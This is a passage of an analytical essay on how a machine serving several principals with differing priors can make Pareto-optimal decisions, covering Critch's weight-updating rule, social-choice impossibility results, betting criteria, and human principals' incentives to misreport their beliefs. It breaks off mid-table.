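*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and her rival, considering a reform. The status quo is worth 0 to both. If international affairs go one way, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to her rival. If they go the other way, the values are swapped. In a simplified version of the example, each politician gives an 80 per cent probability to the case that suits them. Each then expects the reform to be worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−70) = 10, so both support it. But their utilities add up to −40 in either case, so a machine that gives them equal weight will reject the reform whatever probabilities it uses.

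A machine that strongly favoured Ann and shared her forecast would accept this reform, but it would overrule both politicians on some other choice. If two people have different priors, a machine with one prior and one utility function can follow them wherever they agree only if it ignores one of them completely. This follows from results of Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995), which Nakamura (2025) recounts in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*

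Danan and colleagues (2016) tried to solve this problem by allowing each person a range of priors and assuming that she prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them. A planner can then give everyone some weight as long as at least one prior falls within everybody's range. Nakamura shows that this solution can fail if people find some priors more plausible than others. The planner then has to ignore someone unless everyone agrees on a prior that is most plausible. For example, two people might both take seriously any chance of rain between 40 and 60 per cent. If 50 per cent seems most plausible to one and 51 to the other, the planner can give weight to only one of them.

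Kurata and Nakamura study agreements about what to reject. They require that if nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, the planner doesn't think so either. When people's tastes conflict, this again forces the planner to ignore someone, even if everyone has the same range of priors, unless that range is a single prior. They therefore limit the requirement to choices on which tastes don't conflict, which leads to a rule for combining beliefs. However we pick one prior from each person's range, the planner's range must include a weighted average of the priors picked. If Ann's range is 60 to 80 per cent and her rival's is 20 to 30, the planner has to consider at least one figure between 30 and 60. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) starts from a different principle but also arrives at a social belief that combines individuals' beliefs, with weights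 that add up to one.

### A hidden coin toss

All of these planners need beliefs of their own. Critch dropped that requirement and asked only that the machine's policy be Pareto optimal. His derivation has five steps:

1. Every policy π has two scores, E₁[U₁; π] and E₂[U₂; π]. These are the expected utilities that the two principals give it, each using their own beliefs. Plot each policy as a point on a graph, with one score across and the other up.
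2. The machine can choose at random between two policies before it starts, which lets it reach any point on the straight line between them. The points therefore fill a polygon without dents.
3. The Pareto optimal policies lie along the polygon's upper right edge. Because there are no dents, each of them maximises w₁E₁[U₁; π] + w₂E₂[U₂; π] for some pair of weights that add up to one.
4. Now imagine that a hidden coin toss takes place before the machine starts. With probability w₁, the world works as principal 1 believes and the machine's utility function is U₁. Otherwise, the world works as principal 2 believes and the utility function is U₂. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem is exactly the sum in step 3, so the Pareto optimal policies are the best policies for a single POMDP.
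5. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it chose principal 1 is proportional to w₁ times the probability that principal 1 gave to those observations. Since the coin determines both how the world works and whose utility counts, the evidence shifts the weights on the two utility functions too.

At each step, the machine should therefore choose the action a that maximises

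w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | h, a].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and h is that record plus the machine's past actions. P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1's prior gave to those observations, given those actions. E₁[U₁ | h, a] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect if the machine took action a and kept following the rule afterwards. The best action now depends on what the machine will do later, so the formula is recursive, and a programmer solves it backwards from the last step.

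Whenever the machine observes something, it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had given to the observation. If one principal gave it a probability of 60 per cent and another gave it 30, the first principal's weight doubles relative to the second's. The machine then judges each action for each principal using that principal's own updated beliefs. If the principals share a prior, their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

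The equivalence is exact as long as both weights are above zero. If one weight is zero, the machine can follow the rule and still pass up changes that would help the ignored principal without hurting the other. The resulting policy is then Pareto optimal only in the weaker sense used in Critch's first paper, that no other policy is better for both principals.

The imaginary POMDP has one prior and one utility function, but the utility of an outcome depends on how the coin landed. This is state-dependent utility, as in the second reading of the flood insurance. The impossibility theorems assume that nobody has state-dependent utility, so they don't apply to this rule. Critch notes that, oddly, the machine updates as if facts about the world could show whose values are correct. But he stresses that the coin is a fiction. The machine learns nothing about the merits of anyone's values and is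 only carrying out terms that suited both principals when they agreed to them.

### A bet over a cake

Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If they start with equal weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, and a green cake does the opposite. The robot then compares these weighted sums:

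| | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cake | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Green cake | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

The policy gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. They have in effect bet on the colour, and each expects to win. However, *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that an improvement for everyone is less compelling when it depends on different beliefs.

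No fixed weighting can produce this bet. Suppose Alice's weight is fixed at r and Bob's at 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. The robot gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is in between. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Alice, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Bob would then get at most half the cake, so his expected utility would be at most 20. Alice faces the same limit when r is 1/3. Every fixed weighting therefore leaves at least one of them with an expected utility below 27.

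The bet is the robot's best policy whenever Alice's starting weight is between 18 and 82 per cent, so the starting weights need not be equal. If she starts with 90 per cent, the robot still gives her all of a red cake, but a green cake makes the weights equal, so the robot splits it. Under this policy, Alice expects 29 and Bob expects 18.

### How quickly influence moves

Economists have studied the same mechanism in markets where people with different beliefs trade. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only beliefs and discount factors determine who keeps a share of consumption in the long run. The result can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade every kind of risk.

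An online lecture, QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, works through a simple case in which two people share a fixed supply of one good. Let λ be Alice's starting weight, and let L be the probability she gave to everything that has happened, divided by the probability Bob gave to it. Her share is then

λL / (1 − λ + λL),

which is also the probability that Critch's hidden coin chose her.

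Alice gains influence if her beliefs are closer to the truth than Bob's, even if both are wrong. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, each person's model of the world was correct for about half of the observations. The person whose model was closer to the truth overall started with half of the good and had an average share of 92 per cent after 100 periods. If two people are equally wrong in different ways, their shares never stop swinging between almost nothing and almost everything.

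In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small machine that follows Critch's rule. It moved around a grid adapted from FrozenLake, a standard test environment. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would go as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five would slip sideways. The researchers computed the machine's policy beforehand with an approximate method that used 331 sample points to cover its possible beliefs.

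In a world where every move succeeded, the machine first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplies the ratio of the weights by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight raise it about sixfold. In a world where moves could slip, the first move slipped. The principal who believed that moves always succeed had given a slip zero probability, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the machine went to goal 2.

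A principal who is losing influence may want to end the arrangement, so Desai and colleagues also measured the reward that the losing principal would expect. At each position, they ran 100 simulations in which the loser's beliefs were true. In the world without slips, the loser's expected reward stayed high until the machine turned, and then fell sharply. In the slippery world, it fell as soon as the machine made its first move. Critch and Russell acknowledge that agreements like this work only if both principals are willing to honour them after one has lost the bet.

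The machine behaved as the theorem predicts, but the evidence is only two runs in a very simple environment. The researchers also gave the machine both priors, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a machine has to learn them.

### What errors in learned priors do

None of Critch's papers works out the effect of getting a prior wrong, but it is easy to calculate from the recursion. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

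Suppose the robot in the cake example starts with equal weights but wrongly infers that Alice and Bob are each 60 per cent sure of their colour, when they are actually 90 per cent sure. After the robot sees a red cake, giving it all to Alice scores 0.6 × 30 = 18 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot splits it. It does the same with a green cake, and each person loses 7 in expected utility, judged by their own prior. If the robot had inferred 70 per cent, it would have made the right choice, since 0.7 × 30 = 21. Errors in the learned prior do no harm here unless the figure falls below two thirds, when the whole benefit of the bet is lost.

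An error about one person's prior can also benefit that person at the other's expense. Suppose the robot learns Alice's prior correctly but thinks that Bob considers red and green equally likely. When it sees a red cake, Alice's weight is now only 1.8 times Bob's, which is not enough for the robot to give her the whole cake, so it splits the cake between them. A green cake still goes entirely to Bob. Under their actual priors, Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, a loss of 9, while Bob expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, a gain of 2. Bob would therefore have a reason to seem less sure than he is.

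Small errors compound over a long sequence. Suppose that at each of 50 steps, the machine overestimates the probability Alice gave to what happened by 10 per cent. The ratio of her weight to Bob's will be too high by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the two started with equal weight and predicted equally well, she would end up with 99 per cent of the weight. An error of 1 per cent at each step would give her 62 per cent. Random errors partly cancel. If the machine is equally likely to set her probability 10 per cent too high or too low at each step, the ratio will typically be wrong by a factor of about two after 50 steps.

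A machine that fills gaps in someone's prior with its own knowledge, as the language models that imitated survey participants tended to do, is likely to make errors in one direction. Suppose Alice and Bob both think the chance of rain each day is 50 per cent, but it rains on 60 per cent of days. If the machine knows this and attributes the 60 per cent forecast to Alice alone, her weight will be almost three times Bob's after 50 days and more than 1,500 times his after a year, giving her almost complete control even though she never made that forecast.

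A learned probability of zero is even more dangerous. If Alice thought an event had a one-in-a-thousand chance but the machine recorded that she considered it impossible, a single occurrence would permanently remove all her influence. The principal who trusted every move in the FrozenLake experiment really was that certain, but few people are that certain about anything a machine might observe.

An error about a person's prior can be harmless if an error about her utilities cancels it. Suppose the robot thinks that Alice considers the two colours equally likely, but that a whole cake is worth 54 to her if it is red and 6 if it is green, with half a cake worth 36 and 4. This reading fits all of Alice's choices as well as the true one does. Her whole red cake contributes 0.5 × 54 = 27 to the robot's sum, the same as with her real prior and utilities. Every other entry in the table also stays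 the same, so the robot makes the same bet.

The ambiguity between beliefs and values that prevents a machine from advising the householder therefore need not prevent it from serving Alice and Bob. It can use any pair of prior and utility function that correctly predicts how Alice would rank its policies, including bets on the colour. This goes wrong when the machine gets the prior and the utility function from different sources, for instance by asking Alice how much she likes cake but inferring her beliefs from her behaviour under a different assumption about her tastes. This is a good reason for a shared machine to learn both together.

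### What the principals know about each other

Critch assumes that the principals' beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The principals have therefore had the chance to learn from each other's opinions and still disagree.

Without this assumption, accepting the bet may be a mistake. Suppose Alice finds out that Bob expects a green cake because he has seen it through the baker's window. She now thinks the chance of a red cake is at most 10 per cent, so the bet that looked worth 27 to her is worth at most 3. If she hadn't asked why Bob disagreed, she would have given up her half of the cake.

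*The Complexity of Agreement* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann about two people who start with the same prior and then learn different things. If they reason perfectly and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. People whose probabilities are common knowledge can therefore keep disagreeing only if they have different priors or reason imperfectly. The paper also discusses why two people's priors might differ. If the cause is their friends, careers or teachers, they may have started from the same prior and had different experiences. The apparent difference in their priors would then be a difference in evidence, which they could share with each other.

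People may not want to share their information for free. Suppose a robot will plant 100 plots, 50 for Alice and 50 for Bob. Only one of two crops will sell, and Alice thinks each is equally likely, so she expects to sell the produce of 25 plots. Bob has seen the buyers' orders and knows which crop it will be. If he told her, she would need only 25 plots to sell that much, so she could give him up to 25 of her plots in return and be no worse off. But Bob has to convince her that his information is worth the plots before he reveals it. He may prefer to say nothing, since the recursion will give him more weight anyway if his prior predicts the robot's observations better than hers does.

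To arrange such a trade, Critch suggests that each principal could state their beliefs as a function of the other's, and that a fixed-point theorem could then give a pair of beliefs that neither would change. Suppose Alice starts at 90 per cent for red, Bob starts at 10 per cent, and each is willing to settle halfway between their own starting figure and whatever the other ends up believing. The stable pair is about 63 per cent for Alice and 37 per cent for Bob. They still disagree, but the bet is now worth only 19 to each of them, so both prefer to split the cake.

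The method does not determine which pair to use if several are stable. For example, if Alice and Bob would each adopt the other's figure entirely, then every pair in which both have the same probability is stable.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies approximate agreement between several agents without assuming a common prior. But its AI systems have to agree on whatever the human prefers, which is easier than getting two people with competing interests to share what they know.

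### A machine that is unsure of their priors

A machine that has to learn Alice's prior will usually be left with several candidates, each with some probability of being hers. Critch's papers don't cover this case, but the hidden coin extends to it naturally. The coin first selects a principal, and a second random draw then selects one of the outlooks that this principal might have. After the machine has observed o, the weight on candidate k for Alice is

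w₁ × q(k) × P₁ₖ(o),

where q(k) is the machine's probability that she holds outlook k, and P₁ₖ(o) is the probability that this outlook gave to the observations. The machine then adds up the results for all the candidates, and does the same for Bob.

If the robot thinks that Alice's probability of red is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, it needs only the average, 0.7, for a single cake. For a series of cakes, it has to keep the two possible priors separate. Suppose five red cakes arrive in a row and both priors treat the colours as independent. One prior gives this sequence a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the other gives it 0.5⁵, or 0.03, so the average is 0.31. Using 0.7 for every cake would give 0.7⁵, or 0.17, and cut Alice's weight almost in half.

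After the five red cakes, 95 per cent of Alice's weight rests on the candidate prior that gave them the higher probability. The machine should still consider the two candidates equally likely to be hers, because the colour of a cake is no evidence of what she believed. It needs those equal odds to decide whether to ask her. If it asks and she says that she thought red and green equally likely, her weight should fall to about a tenth of what it was.

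Her answer is also an observation, and the recursion multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to every observation. If the principals' beliefs are common knowledge, both already knew what Alice would honestly say, so her answer only informs the machine. But if Bob had given that answer only an even chance, his weight would be halved relative to hers, even though they were never betting on it. It would be safer for the machine to finish asking about priors before the agreement takes effect and the weights begin to change.

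## Whether the machine should act on beliefs that may be false

A machine that has learned someone's prior does not have to act on it. It can use the prior to work out what she values, then pursue those values using better forecasts of its own. Under Critch's rule, the machine evaluates every action for each principal using that principal's own beliefs. Whether a machine should do this is a separate question from whether it can learn those beliefs, and the simplest case to start with is one person.

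### One owner, two forecasts

Suppose a man wants a machine to put all his savings into shares in the company he works for. The shares would give him 100 units of utility if the company has a good year and 20 if it has a bad one. A diversified fund would give him 60 either way. He puts the chance of a good year at 80 per cent, so he expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 from the shares. The machine puts it at 40 per cent, so it expects only 52.

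Consent and predictability both favor using his forecast. He handed over his savings expecting to hold the shares, and by his own forecast, buying the fund would leave him 24 units worse off. He can also predict what a machine that shares his beliefs will do, and notice when something has gone wrong. If it acts on beliefs he doesn't hold, he can't tell whether it is wisely correcting him, malfunctioning, or following the wrong utility function. It is also possible that the machine's forecast is the mistaken one.

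The case for using the machine's forecast is that his savings will depend on how the company does, whatever he expects. What someone prefers can also differ from what is good for him. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, criticizes economists who treated the two as identical, and gives the example of someone who prefers to keep smoking when quitting would be better for him overall. People also accept advice about facts more readily than advice about tastes. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* quotes the economist Robert Aumann's remark that it can be sensible to ask an expert about probabilities, but not about what one's tastes should be.

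The same paper argues that even someone who thinks people have as much right to their own beliefs as to their own tastes would hardly grant that right to an institution that manages other people's money. A pension fund that offered its members half the market's return could not defend itself by saying that it had adopted an optimistic belief on their behalf. A machine also manages other people's affairs, but the optimistic belief in this example is the fund's, not the members'. The example is therefore a better argument against a machine with bad forecasts of its own than against one that follows its owner's forecasts.

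Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, discuss an investor much like this man and decline to judge her. An observer with a more neutral view of the company would want her to diversify, but her choice is the best one by her own beliefs, and under their method they can't condemn it without favoring one set of beliefs over the other.

Separating the man's prior from his evidence removes some of the conflict. Suppose the machine has seen that the company's orders are falling. The man hasn't seen this, but he believes that orders fall before one good year in ten and before eight bad years in ten. Updating his prior on this evidence gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for a good year and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a bad one, so his probability of a good year should drop to one third. The shares are then worth about 47 to him, so the machine should buy the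 fund, a decision that relies only on his own beliefs and a fact he would have accepted.

A real conflict remains if he thinks falling orders mean nothing. The machine can still show him the evidence and explain why it disagrees. If that fails, he might agree to defer to the machine on subjects where he trusts it more than himself. He values the shares and the fund equally at a 50 per cent chance of a good year, so if he averages the two forecasts, he will accept the fund only if he gives the machine's forecast at least three quarters of the weight. The machine could ask him about this before any dispute arises, and if he agreed, it would have his consent to overrule him.

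### When the value rests on the belief

So far we have assumed that the machine can change a person's beliefs without changing their values. This isn't always possible. Suppose a woman treasures a ring because she is certain that it belonged to her grandmother, and keeping it is worth 50 units to her. The machine finds out that the ring came from a shop and receives a good offer for it. If she cares only about the link to her grandmother, the ring may be worth only 2 to her. But after wearing it for twenty years, she may have grown fond of the ring itself, in which case it is still worth 50.

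The machine can't learn which is true from anything she has done. She assigns zero probability to the ring having come from a shop, so how much she would value it in that case has no effect on her choices. Correcting a belief that someone holds with certainty therefore requires knowing the part of their utility function that their behaviour can't reveal. The machine could ask her how she would feel if the ring had come from a shop, but the question would probably reveal that it had, and she may prefer not to know.

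Other beliefs support far more than one possession. A monk may have given up marriage and property because he believes that God wants him to. Suppose the machine judges this belief to be false. If it changes the belief and keeps his preferences, it will treat him as wanting to live in a monastery for no reason. If it tries to work out what he would have wanted without the belief, it will be acting on the preferences of someone who never existed. I think most people would want a machine to act on the monk's own beliefs here, even if they also thought those beliefs were false.

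### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A machine with several principals could do whatever they all agree on, without judging whether their beliefs are true. Economists call this the Pareto principle, and Critch's derivation starts from it. Mongin argued in a 1997 paper that the principle is far too broad. He calls agreement spurious when people prefer the same option for different reasons, and denies that such agreement gives anyone else a reason to choose that option. Under uncertainty, a person's reasons are her probabilities and utilities. The memorial article *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

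Mongin assumes that everyone is rational and can explain their preferences. His argument has three premises:

1. A decision-maker who ranks one option above another needs a reason for doing so.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The decision-maker may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them, without adding views of its own.

In the cake example, Alice favours the bet because she thinks the cake will be red, and Bob favours it because he thinks it will be green. A robot that looked for its own reason to prefer the bet would have to accept both beliefs, which contradict each other.

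Mongin separates the Pareto principle from the political idea that people's decisions are binding because they made them. Voters may unanimously elect a candidate for strategic reasons, even if some of them like him least. The election is still legitimate, although their preferences differed. A defender of the bet could similarly argue that the robot should honour Alice and Bob's signed agreement because they made it, whether or not it is good for them. Mongin's argument undermines the claim that the bet is an improvement, but it leaves open whether they have a right to make it.

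### One prior and one utility function

Spurious agreement also helps to explain Mongin's 1995 impossibility result. We can show why a machine with one prior and one utility function has to ignore somebody by using the strong Pareto principle, which ranks one option above another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.

Suppose the robot has its own probability that the cake will be red and gives some weight to both Alice and Bob. Somebody offers Alice one extra unit of utility if the cake is red, in return for a loss if it is green. She thinks red is nine times as likely, so she will accept any loss below 9. Bob isn't affected, so the robot must approve every such trade that Alice would accept and reject every one that she would refuse. To do that, it must also assign red nine times the probability of green. Similar offers to Bob require it to assign green nine times the probability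 of red. It can't do both, so it has to stop giving weight to either Alice or Bob.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed a solution in 2004, which *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* summarizes. They require the machine to follow unanimous preferences only where people also agree on the relevant probabilities. If Alice and Bob both want to settle something by tossing a fair coin, the robot must respect that, but it need not let them bet on the colour just because both want to. The robot can then average their priors and average their utility functions. With equal weights, it treats the two colours as equally likely. Under these averages, the bet is worth 15 to each person and splitting the cake is worth 20, so the robot splits the cake.

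This method ranks every option, which suits decisions that a group can only make together, such as whether to build nuclear power plants. The robot is in the same position, because it has to do something with the cake. But the restriction also lets the machine ignore agreements that don't depend on anyone being wrong. Suppose Agnes needs $1 million to start a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds. She puts the chance of success at 90 per cent but won't risk her own money. Barry puts it at 30 per cent and can afford the risk, so he supplies the million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They disagree about the company's chances, so the 2004 condition doesn't require the machine to respect their deal, even though both would expect to gain from it at any chance of success above one in six.

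### Separating bets from other trades

Two people who disagree about the future can thus make a deal that doesn't depend on their disagreement. The no-betting criterion of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) is a test for such deals. A change passes only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs and there is a single probability distribution under which they would all still prefer it. None of them has to believe this distribution is correct. Agnes and Barry meet the second condition because they would both still prefer their deal if the chance of success were 50 per cent.

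Let q be a shared probability that the cake will be red. The bet then gives Alice an expected 30q and Bob an expected 30(1 − q).

| Shared probability of red | Bet: Alice | Bet: Bob | Bet: total | Equal split: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 30 | 40 |

The total utility is always 30 for the bet and 40 for the split, because the second half of the cake is worth only 10 to someone who already has the first. Adding the two utilities assumes that Alice's units and Bob's are comparable, but the criterion doesn't need this assumption. Alice prefers the bet to the split only if q is above two thirds, and Bob only if q is below one third. No shared probability satisfies both conditions, so the bet fails the criterion.

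Under the criterion, the bet does not count as an improvement on the split, but this does not make the split better than the bet. If the robot's program already contained the bet, Alice and Bob would both object to removing it, and the criterion would give the robot no reason to remove it.

Whether a bet passes the criterion can also depend on possibilities that nobody takes seriously, since the shared belief can be any belief. Suppose the bet also gives Alice and Bob a banquet worth 100 to each of them if the cake is blue. Both are certain that it won't be, but the bet now passes because it would be worth about 43 to each of them if the three colours were equally likely. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* notes this weakness and says that the criterion requires care in listing the possible states. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, add that the definition may be too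 narrow for people who don't have a single prior.

### Judging by every reasonable belief

Brunnermeier and his co-authors start from a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what a pillow was filled with. Each was 90 per cent sure that he was right. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever won.

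Their belief-neutral criterion turns this observation into a test. The planner takes each weighted average of people's beliefs in turn and uses it to judge everybody's welfare. An arrangement is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can be different for each belief. Under Joe's belief, both men would do better if Wilson handed him $80 and left the pillow alone than if they made the bet.

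The bet on the cake fails the same test. At a shared probability of 50 per cent, the equal split is better for both people. At 90 per cent, the bet gives Alice 27 and Bob 3. If the robot instead gave Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise split it equally, she would get 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27 and Bob would get 0.3 × 20 = 6. A similar alternative exists at every probability between 10 and 90 per cent. The equal split passes at all of them, because the robot cannot help one person without hurting the other under any shared belief. This criterion therefore ranks the split above the bet, whereas the no-betting criterion does not rank them.

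A moral argument also supports the test. By Alice's beliefs, the bet raises her expected utility from 20 to 27 and lowers Bob's from 20 to 3. She can believe that the bet benefits her only by believing that it leaves him much worse off. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe this as a kind of externality, a harm that one person's action imposes on another, though one of the three disagrees with using the word so broadly.

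The test assumes that the planner knows that some people's beliefs are distorted. In the paper, this means that they respond badly to evidence, for example by being overconfident. People who merely began with different priors don't count, and Critch's principals may differ only in that way. Before applying the criterion to Alice and Bob, the robot would need evidence that at least one of them had reasoned badly. It could ask why they want to bet, since they may just enjoy it, or look at how their past bets turned out. The paper's example is evidence that people invest heavily in their own companies and tend to lose money. They can't be spreading their risks, and if they had inside knowledge they should make money, so distorted beliefs are the likely explanation.

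Sometimes arithmetic alone shows that people are mistaken. Suppose 100 drivers all know that ten of them will crash, but each puts his own chance at 2 per cent. A seat belt causes 1 unit of discomfort and prevents 20 units of harm in a crash, so each driver expects a benefit of 0.4 and leaves it off. The drivers' estimates add up to only two crashes, which contradicts the ten they know will happen. With ten crashes, wearing belts would prevent 200 units of harm and cause 100 units of discomfort across the group. The machine can correct the drivers without knowing who will crash or anything else they don't know.

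In other cases the criterion gives no answer. If Wilson had been 90 per cent sure that the pillow was poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow would bring a benefit of $100 and need no replacement, the bet's expected total would be −$35 by Joe's belief and +$85 by Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to leave the market alone in such cases. That advice doesn't help a robot that must decide whether to cut the pillow and has no market to leave alone. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) characterizes how a planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted would choose among those beliefs.

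### Whether the parties would still share a machine

Critch had a practical reason for respecting each party's own beliefs. If the parties dislike the terms of a shared machine, they may build separate ones. Critch mentions disputes between household robots, and an arms race between states that leaves each less time to make its system safe. The parties will judge the terms by their own beliefs, so they may never build a shared machine that would overrule those beliefs.

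Refusing to let a shared robot settle a bet could lead people to bet in a less safe way, as the cake example shows. Suppose Alice and Bob could each buy a robot and send it to fetch the cake. Each is 80 per cent sure that their own robot would get there first, and so expects 24. A shared robot that always splits the cake offers each of them 20, so both turn it down. But the race is also a bet, and under any shared probability it yields at most 30 in total, less any damage the robots do to each other.

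The shared robot could offer just enough of a bet to keep them both. If it settles the bet on the colour with probability 0.6 and otherwise splits the cake, each expects 0.6 × 27 + 0.4 × 20 = 24.2, more than from the race. The expected total is 34 under any shared probability, compared with 40 for the split and at most 30 for the race. A designer who thinks the bet is spurious could still accept these as the best terms available.

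This reply is convincing only for people who are free to reject the machine. Two governments can refuse to share one, and the man with the shares can move his savings to a machine that acts on his beliefs. A patient or a child often can't reject it, and neither can outsiders who would be harmed if both governments turned out to be overconfident. Critch and Russell stress that shared systems have to compete with individual ones for buyers, but what attracts buyers may not be good for anyone else.

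### What each approach has to learn

| How the machine decides | What it must learn |
|---|---|
| By each person's own beliefs, as in Critch's rule | How each person ranks the machine's possible policies, including bets |
| By the machine's beliefs | Utilities separately from priors, even in states the person thinks impossible |
| By averaged priors and utilities | Both separately, and which probabilities people agree on |
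| By the no-betting criterion | Utilities separately from priors, people's preferences between the options, and a sensible list of states |
| By the belief-neutral criterion | Both separately, and evidence that somebody's beliefs are distorted |

Only the first approach can manage without separating beliefs from values. The no-betting criterion doesn't require knowing anyone's prior, but it does require knowing their utility functions. In the original proposal, a regulator applies the criterion to banks and pension funds and specifies their utility functions in advance. A machine that has to infer utilities from behaviour doesn't have that help, so it still has to separate beliefs from values.

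A trade based on different tastes and a bet based on different beliefs can have the same arithmetic. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* compares two people who swap an apple for a banana with two who bet a dollar each on the price of oil. One of the traders values an apple at 2/3 and a banana at 1/3, and the other the reverse. Each starts with one of each fruit, so the swap raises each person's utility from 1 to 4/3. One of the bettors puts the chance of expensive oil at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, so the bet raises each person's expected wealth from $1 to $1.33. Nobody has a reason to talk the traders out of their swap, but the bettors can't both be right about the chance of expensive oil.

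The robot could confuse the two cases. Alice's choices would look the same if she thought the two colours equally likely but valued red cake nine times as much as green. Bob's would look the same if he also thought the colours equally likely but valued green cake nine times as much as red. If the robot interprets their choices this way, it infers that they share a probability of 50 per cent, at which the bet is worth 27 to each of them and the split is worth 20. The bet then passes the no-betting test, as a fair trade between someone who loves red cake and someone who loves green. To apply the test, the robot must first assume something that their choices can't confirm, such as that neither of them cares what colour a cake is.

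## Incentives to misreport beliefs and values

The examples so far have assumed that nobody tries to mislead the machine. That was fair for the drivers whose trips Google's engineers used to learn which routes people prefer, because one trip among 110 million could hardly change the result. Alice, however, is one of only two principals, and she knows that the robot will divide the cake according to what it learns about her.

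Members of a large crowd can have a motive to misreport. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers navigation apps that refine a language model using people's feedback on traffic and routes. Someone who wanted a quieter street could falsely report a jam outside her house. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), people who label training data answer strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers.

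Critch's fifth limitation is that a method for learning priors and utility functions may not lead people to report them honestly. He notes that people might alter their reported beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions affect them. In his other example, Alice may exaggerate her best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what she expects to get if the talks fail, so that Bob concedes a higher starting weight.

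Suppose Alice would get 10 without the shared robot and Bob would get 15. If the robot settles their bet on the colour of the cake, each expects 27. Alice claims her alternative is worth 28. To keep her in the deal, Bob could agree to a coin toss that chooses between the bet and a policy that gives her all of a red cake and half of a green one. She would then expect 28 and he would expect 22.5. But if Bob's alternative were worth 24, he would reject the deal, and Alice would get 10 because of her bluff.

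### A profitable lie about the cake

Alice can also gain by lying about her prior, just as Bob gained when the robot underestimated how sure he was. Suppose the two start with equal weights and Bob honestly reports a 10 per cent chance of red. Alice is 90 per cent sure of red but reports 50 per cent. The robot applies Critch's recursion to these reports and compares the weighted sums below. (This example is an illustrative calculation, not a published result.)

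| | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cake | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |
| Green cake | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

Alice still gets all of a red cake, but now gets half of a green one instead of nothing. By her real beliefs, her expected utility is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, compared with 27 if she is honest. By Bob's beliefs, his expected utility falls from 27 to 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

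The lie works because an honest report gives Alice more weight than she needs when the cake is red. She would have nine times Bob's weight, but anything more than twice his would win her the whole cake. Reporting 50 per cent gives up some of that surplus in exchange for more weight when the cake is green. Any report between 20 and 55 per cent has the same effect. The recursion does reward accurate forecasts, and honesty would be best for Alice if she only wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of her weight relative to Bob's, but what she wants is cake.

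Bob can tell the same lie.

| | Bob honestly reports 10% | Bob reports 50% |
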